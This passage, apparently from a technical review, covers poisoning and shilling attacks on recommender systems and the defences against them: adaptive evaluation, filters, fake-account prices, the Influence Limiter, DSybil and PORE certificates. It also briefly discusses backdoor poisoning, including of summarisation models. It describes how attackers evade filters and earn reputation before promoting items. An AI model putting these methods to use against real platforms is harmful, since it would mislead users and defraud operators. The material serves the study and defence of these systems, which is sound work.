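The tester has to search for weaknesses in the defence if the attacker will. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of the defence and limited only by the threat model. The threat model sets out what the attacker wants, knows and can do, such as adding at most $e$ fake users. If the developer then changes the defence, the old attack is no longer adaptive and the tester needs a new one.

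Carlini and colleagues argue that the tester should assume the attacker knows how the defence works. This is an old rule in cryptography, where designers keep the key secret but assume attackers will learn the method. An operator may keep information secret if it is easy to replace and hard to work out from the system's behaviour. A filter's formula is not easy to replace, because an operator cannot invent a new kind of filter each time one leaks.

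For a recommender with a filter, an adaptive attack adds a constraint to the attacker's optimisation problem:

$$\max_F\ H\big(\theta^*(F)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad s(f)\le\tau\ \text{ for every } f\in F$$

As before, $F$ is the set of fake profiles, $\theta^*(F)$ is the model after training on them and $H$ is the attacker's success. The filter gives each profile a suspicion score $s$ and removes those that score above a threshold $\tau$.

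Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, solved approximate versions of this problem for linear classifiers. They tested five filters, each of which discarded the most suspicious 5 per cent of each class. The five criteria for suspicion were that a data point was far from the average of its class, far from that average along the line between the two classes, badly fitted by the model, outside the main patterns found by a method closely related to PCA, or far from its nearest neighbours. Older poisoning attacks all failed against these filters.

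The new attacks got past the defences. By adding 3 per cent poisoned data, Koh and colleagues raised the error of a spam detector from 3 to 24 per cent and that of a film-review classifier from 12 to 29 per cent. They placed many poisoned points close together, so that each had near neighbours and training strongly favoured fitting them. They also proved that concentrating the points need not weaken an attack. For two common linear classifiers and a fixed filter of a suitable shape, an attacker can achieve any result possible with many different points by using only two, repeated as often as necessary.

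Clustering the fake profiles would help the PLSA filter find them, and Cheng and Hurley beat that filter by spreading the profiles out. The best way to hide fake profiles depends on the detector, so an attack that defeated one defence may be a poor test of another.

Even a deliberate adaptive test can miss a defence's weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, all meant to protect a trained classifier against small changes to its input. Almost all of the developers had tried adaptive attacks, a practice that was almost unknown in 2017. The team still got past all thirteen defences and reduced their accuracy substantially below what the developers had reported.

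Tramèr and colleagues defeated the thirteen defences with well-known tools, using simpler attacks than those in the original tests. The developers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one. Some had also optimised the wrong quantity, so even a perfect search would have missed the successful attacks. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the developers had not shown how well their techniques worked, not that the techniques were worthless. They picked the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not an estimate of how many defences would fail, but they settled on the list before they knew the outcomes.

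Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, suggest a reason for such failures. A developer can measure performance only against existing attacks, and tends to adjust the defence until those attacks stop working. These adjustments may hinder the attacks' search without making the defence more robust. When Uesato and colleagues switched to gradient-free attacks, the accuracy of several defences fell to nearly zero.

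Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive testing, since no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences. A fixed set of varied attacks can still show that many defences are weaker than reported. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) ran four attacks on more than 50 models from 35 defences and counted an image as a failure if any of the four succeeded. Accuracy under attack was almost always lower than the developers had reported, even though the attacks were not adjusted for each defence.

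Recommender researchers could borrow the idea, but an attacker can choose a different attack for each image, whereas a recommender trains on one poisoned matrix that affects every user. If one attack succeeds against Alice and another against Ben, neither user is safe, yet there may be no single attack that succeeds against both. Combining the worst results for each user is therefore a fair test of a claim to protect each user individually, but it can overstate the total damage from one attack.

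### Recent retests of poisoning defences

The thirteen defences above deal with altered inputs, but retests of defences against poisoned training data have been just as discouraging. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, tested four defences for models that predict a number, including TRIM, which Hidano and Kiyomoto adapted for recommenders. The attackers balanced damage to the model against the risk of detection, without knowing which defence they faced. Most of the defences failed, and in some cases the defended model did worse than an undefended one.

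In a small artificial example, TRIM began to miss poisoned points once they made up about 24 per cent of the data, even though it was given their exact number. By then the poisoned points had pulled the model so far towards them that it fitted them at least as well as the genuine ones. Fake ratings can easily make up a larger share than that of a single film's ratings, even when the attack is small relative to the whole user base.

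Another of the four, SEVER, came with a mathematical guarantee. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues point out that real attacks rarely satisfy its assumptions, so those assumptions also need checking wherever someone wants to rely on the proof. They proposed replacing SEVER with BayesClean, which removes points too far outside the range that is plausible under a Bayesian model. BayesClean did better than most of the others when there were many poisoned points. However, the attack in those tests was not designed around BayesClean, so the evidence for it is the same kind as the earlier evidence for TRIM.

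A larger review covers backdoor attacks, which poison a model so that it misbehaves only when a hidden trigger appears in its input. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, examined 183 papers on defences and found that only about 58 per cent considered an adaptive attacker. They also ran over 3,000 experiments, testing 16 defences against five existing attacks. On the largest of three image datasets, only one defence both stopped the attacks and preserved the model's accuracy. Some defences can stop a sophisticated attack and still fail against a crude one, so success against the hardest known attack does not show that a defence will stop easier ones.

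Some defences hold up against attacks designed to defeat them. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) describes two defences for models that summarise text. The first looks for poisoned training examples, and the second checks the finished model. The researchers designed attacks that targeted the assumptions behind each. One attack cut the share of poisoned examples that the first defence caught from 90.4 to 73.8 per cent, but the second still identified every poisoned model. Its score was 8.1, only slightly above the threshold of 7.5, so an attacker who also tried to lower that score might escape detection. Even so, this result is much more informative than a test with attacks that ignored the defence.

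### Making attacks unprofitable

Many researchers on recommender robustness aim to make attacks cost more than they earn, rather than to prevent every attack. On this view, worst-case robustness is the wrong standard, because it considers the most damaging possible attack, even if no real person could find it, and assumes an attacker who knows every genuine rating and the details of the algorithm.

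An imperfect filter can succeed by making an attack unprofitable. In an invented example, a site has a million users, and an attacker opens 10,000 accounts at 12 cents each, for $1,200. Without a filter, the attack puts a product in front of 3 per cent of users. If one in a hundred of those 30,000 people buys it and the attacker earns $5 per sale, the income is $1,500, a profit of $300. A filter that cuts the reach to 1 per cent reduces the income to $500, so the attacker loses $700 even though the product still reaches 10,000 users.

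Several results support this approach. In *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, PCA filtering and two other defences each weakened every attack tested on MovieLens 1M, including the paper's own. That attack was designed to work on many different recommenders rather than to evade filters, and the same is probably true of many real attacks. An attacker who wants to evade a filter has to learn which one the site uses, and may waste accounts finding out.

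Operators can also update their filters without waiting for a complete theory. Examples are the overlap check that found the copied profiles and the use of item titles by Li and colleagues. An operator who discovers fake profiles late can still delete them and retrain the model, but the attacker keeps whatever the attack gained in the meantime, so the speed of the response matters as much as the accuracy of the filter.

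The case has weak points. Attackers' limited knowledge of the ratings protects a site less than one might hope, since Huang and colleagues' attack lost little of its effect when it used only 30 per cent of them. Adapting an attack to a site may also be getting easier, since the AGAS system of Nguyen and colleagues does it without human help. Some attackers, such as those who want to hurt a rival or spread a political message, may accept a financial loss.

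A filter can do harm beyond missing an attack. Filters remove genuine users, and the regression tests by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues included defences that were worse than having no defence. An operator who relies on a filter may also stop looking for other signs of trouble.

### What accounts cost, and what is still unknown

To judge whether attacks are profitable, an operator needs to know what accounts cost, what a promoted item earns, and how often real attackers succeed against the filter. Good data exist on the cost of accounts. Many sites check new accounts by sending a code to a phone number, and vendors openly sell these verifications. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) describes an index that tracks daily verification prices for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The table uses average prices for the year to July 2025 from the University of Cambridge's *Price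 of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*.

| Verification | Average price | Cost of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, worldwide | $0.12 | $1,200 |
| All platforms, Russia | $0.08 | $800 |
| All platforms, United States | $0.26 | $2,600 |
| All platforms, Australia | $3.24 | $32,400 |
| All platforms, Japan | $4.93 | $49,300 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo identification. Such a rule can raise an attacker's costs many times over, whatever the fake profiles contain. A site can also make attacks harder itself, for example by accepting ratings only from people who have bought the item.

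The prices are only a rough guide to what an attack costs. Some verifications fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, 21 per cent of attempts succeeded with one large provider and over 90 per cent with another. An attacker also has to keep the accounts active and avoid being blocked. But attackers can also buy accounts in other ways. *A black market for upvotes and likes* (2018) found a client who paid $251.90 for 2,290 YouTube accounts, or 11 cents each. Real people had created them, which defeats detectors that look for accounts with a common creator.

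Sharing resources between accounts lowers the cost further. *Identity Amortization* (2026) uses older published prices to estimate that a single phone-verified account costs about 15 cents, almost all of it for the verification. But one SIM card can verify several accounts. If a 14-cent card verifies five, the cost per account falls to about 3 cents. The attacker in the example above would then pay about $340 for 10,000 accounts, and the filtered attack would be profitable again. The attacker could also use the same accounts to promote several products.

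There is much less evidence on the other two questions. Companies rarely publish the attacks they find, because that would expose their weaknesses. Most of the results described here come from simulated attacks on public datasets, and Lam and Riedl found no sign of shilling when they searched MovieLens. Without field data, nobody can tell how closely real attacks resemble the simulated ones, or what share of them a given filter stops. The published evidence does not establish that filters make attacks unprofitable, though the argument is plausible.

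An operator could collect some of this evidence by checking a random sample of the accounts that passed the filter. The $3/k$ rule is valid here because the sample comes from the site's actual users, whatever attack the fake ones belong to. If investigators who can recognise fake accounts check 1,000 and find none, the operator can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 0.3 per cent of accounts are fake. But on a site with a million users, that allows up to 3,000 fake accounts, and IndirectAD was designed to work with 500 to 1,000. To rule out 500, investigators would have to check about 6,000 accounts and find no fakes.

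Prices also matter for certificates, because someone has to choose $e$, the number of fake users the proof covers. If each verification costs 12 cents, a proof that covers ten fake users protects against an attacker with a budget of $1.20. If each account costs $5, the same proof protects against a budget of $50. The practical protection from a certificate therefore depends on both $e$ and how hard the site makes it to open an account.

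## Limiting each rater's influence, with a proved bound on damage

An operator can also limit each account's influence until its ratings have proved useful, without trying to work out which accounts are fake. Resnick and Sami (2007), in *The influence limiter*, designed such a scheme and proved a bound on the damage that a given number of fake accounts can do.

The Influence Limiter runs on top of an ordinary recommender and keeps a separate record for each person it advises. Ratings of a film arrive one at a time, and each may change the film's prediction for Alice. If she later rates the film herself, accounts whose ratings moved the prediction towards her opinion gain influence over her future predictions, and accounts whose ratings moved it away lose influence. The idea comes from prediction markets, where traders make money by moving a price towards the truth.

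Resnick and Sami explain in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008) that no account can do more harm than the good it has already done plus a small allowance of $c/n$. Here $n$ is the number of fake accounts the operator wants to withstand, and $c$ is the total damage the operator will tolerate.

### The update rule

Suppose that Alice either likes a film ($y=1$) or does not ($y=0$), and that the prediction $q$ is the probability that she will like it. Rater $j$ now rates the film. At full weight, this rating would change the prediction to $p_j$. The limiter moves it only part of the way:

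$$q'=(1-\beta_j)\,q+\beta_j\,p_j,\qquad \beta_j=\min(1,R_j)$$

$R_j$ is the rater's reputation with Alice, which starts at $c/n$. When she gives her own opinion, the system updates it:

$$R_j\leftarrow R_j+\beta_j\left[(y-q)^2-(y-p_j)^2\right]$$

The bracket is the squared error before the rating minus the squared error the rating would have produced at full weight. It is positive if the rating would have reduced the error.

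In the invented example below, the operator sets $n=10$ and $c=1$, so everyone starts with a reputation of 0.1. Each prediction starts at 0.5, and a high rating at full weight would raise it to 0.9. Ben gives high ratings to four films that Alice turns out to like. An attacker gives high ratings first to two films that she turns out to like, then to two that she turns out to dislike. Ben and the attacker rate different films, so neither affects the other's score.

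| Film | Ben's reputation | Prediction after Ben's rating | Attacker's reputation | Prediction after attacker's rating | Attacker's effect on squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.54 | 0.100 | 0.54 | −0.038 |
| 2 | 0.124 | 0.55 | 0.124 | 0.55 | −0.047 |
| 3 | 0.154 | 0.56 | 0.154 | 0.56 | +0.065 |
| 4 | 0.191 | 0.58 | 0.068 | 0.53 | +0.028 |
| Afterwards | 0.236 | | 0.030 | | |

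Each helpful rating multiplies a rater's reputation by 1.24, and each misleading one multiplies it by 0.44. After four films, the attacker has done net damage of about 0.008. Lying about every later film would bring the total to only 0.03, because each lie has less effect than the one before. An attacker who lied from the start would do about 0.07 of damage, still less than the allowance of 0.1.

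### Why the total cannot exceed c

The proof relies on the squared error being a convex function of the prediction. Moving a prediction a fraction $\beta$ of the way towards a bad value therefore adds at most $\beta$ times the error that the full move would add. The update rule subtracts this upper bound from the rater's reputation, so the harm a rater does is never more than the reputation they lose. Convexity also means that when a rater improves a prediction, the error falls by at least as much as their reputation rises.

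Reputation also cannot fall below zero. The squared error lies between 0 and 1, so one film can cost a rater at most $\beta_j$, which is never more than $R_j$. Adding up all the films gives

$$\text{net damage by rater } j\ \le\ R_j^{\text{start}}-R_j^{\text{end}}\ \le\ \frac{c}{n}$$

and $n$ fake accounts together can do at most $n\times c/n=c$.

Resnick and Sami call a recommender with this property $(n,c)$-robust. The result needs mild technical assumptions about how attackers behave, but none about the number or share of honest users. The bound would hold even if every account but Alice's were fake, as long as there were no more than $n$ fake accounts, whereas a median fails once most ratings are fake. Honest raters have no reason to distort their ratings, because a rater who wants as much influence as possible does best by making the predictions accurate.

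The operator still has to choose $c$ carefully. Turning one perfectly correct prediction into a perfectly wrong one does a total damage of 1, and a shilling attack may need to change the prediction for only one film. Suppose the prediction for a bad film is 0.1, and 100 new fake accounts each give it a rating that would raise the prediction to 1 at full weight. With $n=100$ and $c=1$, they raise it to 0.67, which is enough to get the film recommended, but with $c=0.1$ they raise it to only 0.19.

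### What honest raters lose

The limiter also discards most of a new honest rater's contribution. Resnick and Sami proved that the total information lost from each genuine rater, across all the items they rate, is at most of order $\log(n/c)$. The bound is logarithmic because a helpful rater's reputation grows by multiplication, so a rater who starts with a much lower reputation needs only a few more steps to catch up.

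The table continues Ben's example with $c=1$. It shows how many helpful ratings Ben needs to reach full influence, and how many full-weight ratings would make up for what Alice loses in the meantime. It also gives the cost of the accounts, again assuming 12 cents each.

| Fake accounts covered | Cost to the attacker | Helpful ratings needed | Loss, in full-weight ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1.20 | 11 | 6 |
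| 1,000 | $120 | 33 | 26 |
| 1,000,000 | $120,000 | 65 | 59 |

The protection grows by a factor of 100,000, while the wait grows only by a factor of about six. But the scheme looks better here than it would on a real site, because each of Ben's ratings in this example moves the prediction a long way in the right direction. On a real site, other people's ratings would usually have moved it most of the way already, so Ben's reputation would grow more slowly.

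Ben also earns reputation with Alice only from films that both have rated, and only when Ben rated first. In the invented catalogue used earlier to explain PCA, two typical users shared about 27 films. If Ben rated half of them before Alice did, about 13 count towards his reputation. That is enough for full influence when the scheme covers ten fake accounts, but not when it covers 1,000. Garcin and colleagues describe the drawback of this robustness as large. It probably is for people who rate a few dozen films, although someone who rates thousands would hardly notice it.

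Pooling feedback from many people would let honest raters build reputations faster. Resnick and Sami listed doing this safely as an open problem, because an attacker can enter false feedback as easily as false ratings. *With a Little Help From My Friends* (De Toni, 2026) examines a related danger, collective manipulation of recommenders designed to control risk. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* proves a bound on each user's worst-case loss that does not depend on the number of users and holds simultaneously for groups with incompatible tastes. But it concerns people deciding whether to interact with one another, not film ratings.

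### Why no method can avoid the loss

Resnick and Sami (2008) proved in *The information cost of manipulation-resistance in recommender systems* that any $(n,c)$-robust method must, in the worst case, discard information of order $\log(n/c)$ from each genuine rater. The Influence Limiter's worst-case loss is therefore within a constant factor of the minimum possible.

The proof uses attackers who rate at random. A recommender needs many ratings to tell a well-informed rater from a lucky guesser, and it has to treat them alike until it has enough.

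Suppose 1,000 fake accounts guess by tossing a coin whether Alice will like each film. About 500 of them have a perfect record after one film, 31 after five, and one after ten. An honest rater who has been right ten times in a row has the same record as that last guesser. If the recommender relies on raters with perfect records after only five films, it also relies on about 31 guessers, who will mislead Alice about half the time. To reduce that number to about one, it has to wait about $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$ films, or 20 if there are a million guessers.

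However many correct ratings the recommender demands, an attacker who can open unlimited fake accounts can open enough for some to meet the demand by luck. A recommender that is robust to any number of fakes must therefore discard everything genuine raters contribute, which makes it useless as a collaborative filter. An operator who wants a guarantee of this kind must limit the number of accounts by some other means, such as the cost of verification.

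### Working within the bound

The bound applies to net damage over all films, so it does not protect any particular film. If the attacker in the example gives 11 helpful ratings before lying, the account has full influence and can move the target film from 0.5 to 0.9 in one step. The helpful ratings reduced the squared error by 1.27 in total and the lie added 0.56, so by the scheme's accounting Alice is better off, even though the attacker has promoted the film. Resnick and Sami argue that attackers have no incentive to attack when damage is limited. That holds for someone who wants to make the recommender less accurate, but a seller with one product may be willing to rate other people's products accurately in order to promote their own.

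Those accurate ratings may not have helped Alice much either. The scheme measures only the immediate change in a prediction, an approach Resnick and Sami call myopic. Suppose a fake account with full influence rates an obviously good film just before Ben does and moves the prediction from 0.5 to 0.9. The fake account gets the credit, and Ben's rating, which would have had the same effect, now changes nothing. The fake account can then use its credit to promote a film that Ben has not rated. It can repeat this indefinitely, so Alice's total loss can be many times $c$ compared with a site that had no fake accounts.

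A fake rating can also do damage later, through other people's ratings. In an ordinary collaborative filter, it may change which users look similar to Alice, so that the next honest rating moves her prediction the wrong way. The limiter then counts the error against the honest rater. Resnick and Sami considered this threat more serious in recommenders than in markets, because an attacker who knows the algorithm can calculate the later effects. They left a defence against it to future work.

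The bound also depends on Alice eventually rating the film. If a nuke attack succeeds, the film disappears from her recommendations, she never watches it, and the fake account loses no influence for its false rating. The update rule also assumes that Alice rates each film before the rater influences the next. If a fake account could rate 50 films before she had rated any of them, it could use the same allowance 50 times, unless the operator divided the allowance among the films awaiting her rating.

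A defence needs some feedback from Alice if fake accounts may outnumber honest ones. An attacker could create a group whose members agree with one another as closely as real users do, but about the wrong films, and only Alice's own ratings would reveal which group shares her taste. Certificates based on majority votes don't need her feedback, but they hold only if the number of fake accounts is limited relative to the genuine data.

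### DSybil

In *DSybil* (2009), Yu, Shi and colleagues objected to schemes that reward the earliest voters, because an attacker who knows that an item will be popular can gain unearned credit by having fake accounts vote for it first. In their system, an account gains trust only when the user receiving recommendations needed its help.

DSybil handles items that are either good or bad for Alice, such as news stories on Digg, and uses only votes in favour. Every account starts with no trust. DSybil recommends a story if the accounts that voted for it have enough combined trust. If no story reaches that threshold, DSybil picks one at random.

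When Alice likes a story picked at random, any of its voters who have no trust first split a small fixed amount, and then the trust of all its voters doubles. When she dislikes a story, its voters lose half their trust. When she likes a story that had already reached the threshold, no one gains trust, because one more vote made no difference.

Yu and colleagues measured the damage as the number of bad recommendations that Alice follows. Against any attack, its expected value is at most

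$$\frac{1+2p}{p f}\,D\,\big\lceil \log_2 4(W+M)\big\rceil$$

$M$ is the largest number of fake accounts voting for any one item, $W$ is the largest number of honest accounts doing so, and $p$ is the smallest share of good items in any round. $D$ is the number of people with Alice's taste whose votes together cover a fraction $f$ of the good items. With $p=0.5$, $f=0.6$, $D=5$ and $W=1{,}000$, the bound is 533 bad recommendations when $M$ is 10,000 and 1,200 when $M$ is ten billion. Yu and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do better than order $D\log M$ in this setting.

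The guarantee is useful only if $D$ is small, meaning that a few like-minded people vote on a great many items. Yu and colleagues checked this on a year of Digg data, with 44.7 million votes by 496,622 users on 36,103 stories. If 1 per cent of users shared Alice's taste, fewer than five of them were enough to cover 60 per cent of the stories. If all users had voted equally often, it would have taken at least 240. The data did not show which users shared tastes, so Yu and colleagues picked the like-minded users at random. Real tastes cluster, and someone who does not share the heaviest voters' interests could need many more like-minded users.

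In their experiments, about 12 per cent of recommendations were bad when each story had up to ten billion fake votes and an average of 1,239 honest ones. The figure fell to 4 per cent if Alice had used the system for a month before the attack began.

DSybil can withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts over time, but only if the fake votes on each item are limited, so it need not contradict Resnick and Sami's impossibility result. Its bound grows without end as $M$ does. To enforce a limit, Yu and colleagues proposed making every account solve a one-minute computational puzzle each week once the votes on an item passed a threshold such as a billion. Casting ten billion votes for one story would then take a network of about a million hijacked computers. DSybil also needs Alice's feedback, and Yu and colleagues say it does not yet suit sites with five-star ratings, such as Netflix or Amazon.

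### Linear algorithms

*Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering* instead derives a bound from the form of the prediction algorithm. It covers the linear algorithms described earlier, which mix what the genuine and the fake profiles would each have produced, in proportion to their numbers. Yan and Van Roy (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, a longer version, show that if a share $r$ of the profiles is fake and a person has rated $m$ products, then

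$$\text{average distortion}\ \le\ \frac{1}{m}\ln\frac{1}{1-r}$$

They measure distortion by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

If the genuine profiles alone would give a person's whole series of ratings a probability $P$, the mixture gives it at least $(1-r)P$, whatever the fake profiles contain. The logarithm of the first probability divided by the second is therefore at most $\ln\frac{1}{1-r}$. For this measure, the distortion of the whole series is the sum of the distortions of the individual predictions, so dividing the bound by $m$ bounds the average distortion per prediction.

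If 10 per cent of profiles are fake, the root mean square distortion in predicted ratings for a person who has rated 22 products is less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.2 stars on a five-star scale. An attacker who concentrated all the distortion on one film could shift its predicted rating by about 0.9 stars.

The theorem assumes that the person's ratings follow the pattern the algorithm would have learned from honest data. It also counts fake profiles as a share of all profiles, not of those that have rated the target, which helps protect obscure films. But the linear algorithm that Yan and Van Roy tested protects them by treating a missing rating as equally likely to have any value. When few people have rated a film, its predicted rating for a newcomer therefore stays near the middle of the scale, whether the film is good or bad.

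Nearest-neighbour algorithms have no such bound. Yan and Van Roy constructed a case in which each fake profile copies an honest one and adds wrong ratings for the products it left unrated. The copies match the user as well as the honest profiles do, so they never drop out of the neighbourhood, and the distortion stays at 0.24 however many products the user rates.

Yan and Van Roy also ran an experiment with 4,000 genuine Netflix users, adding enough fake profiles to make up 10, 30 or 50 per cent of the total. The damage to the linear algorithm and naive Bayes stayed below the theoretical bound, while the damage to the nearest-neighbour algorithm far exceeded it. The fake profiles promoted half of the 500 films at once, so the experiment is weak evidence about attacks on a single film. All three algorithms predicted ratings reasonably well, but less accurately than Netflix's own system at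 the time.

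## Majority vote over random subsets of users, with a certificate

A majority vote can protect Alice without any feedback from her. If only a few accounts are fake, a small random group of users probably contains none of them, so an attack probably cannot affect a recommender trained on that group alone. PORE, which Jia and colleagues presented in 2023, trains many such recommenders and combines their votes to choose each user's list. The method includes a proof of how much of the list survives an attack.

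For each user $u$, PORE takes a set of items $I_u$, such as those the user is known to like, and computes a number $r$, called the certified intersection size. At least $r$ items from $I_u$ are guaranteed to stay in the user's top-N list, no matter how $e$ fake users rate items.

### How the vote works

PORE draws $s$ of the $n$ users at random and trains an ordinary recommender on their ratings alone. This base recommender suggests $N'$ items to each of those $s$ users only. The item probability $p_i$ is the share of all possible subsets of $s$ users whose recommender would suggest item $i$ to user $u$. PORE shows $u$ the $N$ items with the highest item probabilities.

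In a 2023 conference talk, Jia and colleagues illustrated the vote with four real users, one fake user and four subsets of two users each. Three of the subsets include the third user. Two of those contain only real users, and their recommenders suggest item 1. The other contains the fake user, and its recommender suggests item 2. Item 1 wins by two votes to one, whereas a single recommender trained on all five users would have switched to item 2.

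Item probabilities are low because most subsets do not include Alice. In MovieLens 100K, with 943 users and $s=200$, she is in $200/943 \approx 0.212$ of the subsets. No film can have an item probability above 0.212 for her, even if every recommender trained on her ratings suggests it. When $N'=1$, her item probabilities for all films add up to 0.212.

### What a fake user can change

An attack with $e$ fake users raises the number of users to $n'=n+e$. All the old subsets remain possible, and the recommenders trained on them vote as before. The attack only adds new subsets, each containing at least one fake user. The proof assumes the worst case, in which the attacker controls every vote from these new subsets.

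What matters for Alice is the number of new subsets that include her. Divided by the total number of old subsets, it is

$$\sigma=\frac{\binom{n'-1}{s-1}-\binom{n-1}{s-1}}{\binom{n}{s}}=\frac{s}{n'}\cdot\frac{\binom{n'}{s}}{\binom{n}{s}}-\frac{s}{n}$$

Jia and colleagues' theorem uses the second form. For one fake user among 943 real ones, with $s=200$, its first term is $\frac{200}{944}\times\frac{944}{744}=0.2688$. Subtracting 0.2121 leaves $\sigma=0.057$. The same calculation gives $\sigma=0.129$ for two fake users and $\sigma=0.219$ for three.

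On this scale, a film in $I_u$ keeps at least its old item probability $p_i$, and a film outside $I_u$ can rise to at most $p_j+\sigma$. The true probabilities are all lower by the same factor because there are now more subsets, but this does not change which film wins.

Jia and colleagues derive these bounds from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Hurley and colleagues had used to design detectors. Here the lemma's two distributions are those of the random subsets drawn before and after the attack. The proof uses only how often the base recommenders suggested a film before the attack, not which of them did. The lemma gives the worst case consistent with that frequency, in which a film in $I_u$ gets no votes from the new subsets and a film outside it gets all of them. The standard lemma handles one film at a time, but Jia and colleagues proved a version that handles several together, using the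 limit of $N'$ films that each base recommender can suggest to one user.

### Bounding several films together

Bounding one film at a time would limit the certificate to two fake users. With three, $\sigma$ is 0.219, which is more than the 0.212 that a unanimous choice can score.

However, an attacker who wants to remove Alice's films from her list has to replace them with others. If fewer than $r$ films from $I_u$ remain in a list of $N$, at least $N-r+1$ outside films must have entered it, each with at least as many votes as the film it displaced. When $N'=1$, each corrupted recommender has only one vote for Alice, so the attacker has to split the votes among all those films, and the film with the fewest votes cannot have more than their average.

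Theorem 1 combines the two bounds. Leaving out a negligible rounding step, $r$ is the largest number for which

$$\underline p_{(r)}>\min\left\{\overline p_{v_1}+\sigma,\ \min_{1\le c\le N-r+1}\frac{\overline P_c+N'\sigma}{c}\right\}$$

The left side is a lower bound on the $r$th-highest item probability in $I_u$. The right side uses the $N-r+1$ films outside $I_u$ with the highest upper bounds. The lowest of those bounds is $\overline p_{v_1}$, and $\overline P_c$ is the sum of the lowest $c$ of them. As $r$ rises, the left side falls and the right side rises, so PORE can find the largest valid $r$ by binary search. If no $r$ satisfies the condition, PORE certifies nothing for that user.

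In an invented example with $N=10$ and $N'=1$, Alice's set $I_u$ contains three films with item probabilities of 0.08, 0.05 and 0.03. The ten strongest outside films have 0.004 each. With one fake user, any single outside film could reach 0.061, so bounding each film separately protects only Alice's first film. But the attacker needs eight outside films to match one of her films to displace it, and those eight can average at most $0.004+0.057/8=0.011$, so all three of her films are safe.

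The table below continues the example. Its last column gives the highest $r$ the formula allows for any user with these settings. A user reaches it only if every recommender trained on that user's ratings votes for one of $r$ films in $I_u$, with the votes evenly divided among those films. All figures are calculated from the formula, without accounting for estimation error.

| Fake users | $\sigma$ | Alice's subsets that contain a fake user | $r$ for Alice, films bounded separately | $r$ for Alice, films bounded together | Highest $r$ for any user |
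|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.057 | 21% | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.129 | 38% | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.219 | 51% | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.480 | 69% | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 | 0.896 | 81% | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 10 | 2.029 | 91% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 2.620 | 93% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The certificate cannot cover more than ten fake users. To remove every film in $I_u$, the attacker must raise ten outside films above the best of Alice's. Even if those ten films had no votes before, ten fake users can give them an average of up to 0.203, just under the maximum of 0.212. Eleven can give them 0.262, which exceeds that maximum. With ten fake users, the certificate therefore covers a user only if about 96 per cent of the relevant recommenders agree on one film.

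Smaller subsets raise the limit because they are less likely to include a fake user, and with $s=100$ it is 21 fake users. On MovieLens 1M, with 6,040 users and $s=500$, the limit is 27. At 12 cents an account, an attacker could exceed that limit for less than four dollars.

The number of films each base recommender suggests, $N'$, also matters. With $N'=10$, a corrupted recommender can vote for ten outside films at once, so the attacker no longer has to divide the votes among them, and the limit drops to two fake users. But an uncorrupted recommender can also vote for ten of Alice's films, so $r$ can be as high as 10 within that limit. Jia and colleagues likewise found in their experiments that a larger $N'$ gave better guarantees against very few fake users, while a smaller one gave guarantees that held against more of them.

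### Estimating the item probabilities

There are about $10^{210}$ ways to choose 200 users from 943, so nobody can compute the item probabilities exactly. PORE trains a random sample of $T$ base recommenders, by default 100,000, and counts how many suggest each film to each user. From these counts it computes a lower bound on the probability of each film in $I_u$ and an upper bound for each film outside it, using the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to turn a count into a confidence interval.

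With so many users and films, some intervals would miss the true value by chance. Jia and colleagues therefore divide the permitted error, $\alpha=0.001$, among all users and films. On MovieLens 100K, each bound may fail with a probability of about 6 in 10 billion, which keeps the probability that $r$ is wrong for even one user to at most 0.1 per cent.

This strictness loosens the bounds only slightly when $T$ is large. If 5,000 of 100,000 recommenders suggest a film, its estimated probability is 0.05 and its lower bound is about 0.046. A film that none of them suggests has an upper bound of 0.0002. With only 1,000 recommenders, that upper bound would be 0.021, a tenth of the highest probability any film can have.

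Training 100,000 recommenders on 200 users each means processing the equivalent of about 21,000 copies of the whole dataset, although an operator can train them in parallel. Jia and colleagues reported that training time grew in proportion to both $s$ and $T$. For MovieLens 10M, which has about ten million ratings, they used subsets of 5,000 users and cut $T$ to 1,000.

This would be harder still on a large site. With a million users, a limit of 1,000 fake users would require subsets of no more than about 2,400 users, so Alice would be in only 0.24 per cent of them. To give her as many votes as she gets on MovieLens 100K, the operator would have to train nearly nine million recommenders.

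A working system also departs slightly from the theorem. The certificate describes the vote over all possible subsets, but the site bases its list on a sample of them, so films that are almost tied may come out in a different order.

### Accuracy without an attack

Jia and colleagues trained on 75 per cent of each user's ratings and used the films in the remaining 25 per cent as test items. Precision is the share of a user's ten recommended films that are among those test items. They tried two base algorithms, item-based filtering and Bayesian personalised ranking (BPR), which learns to rank the items a user has rated above those they have not. The table compares the ensemble with a single recommender trained on all the training data.

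| Dataset | Base algorithm | Precision, single recommender | Precision, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 100K | Item-based | 0.331 | 0.333 |
| MovieLens 100K | BPR | 0.350 | 0.352 |
| MovieLens 1M | Item-based | 0.270 | 0.263 |
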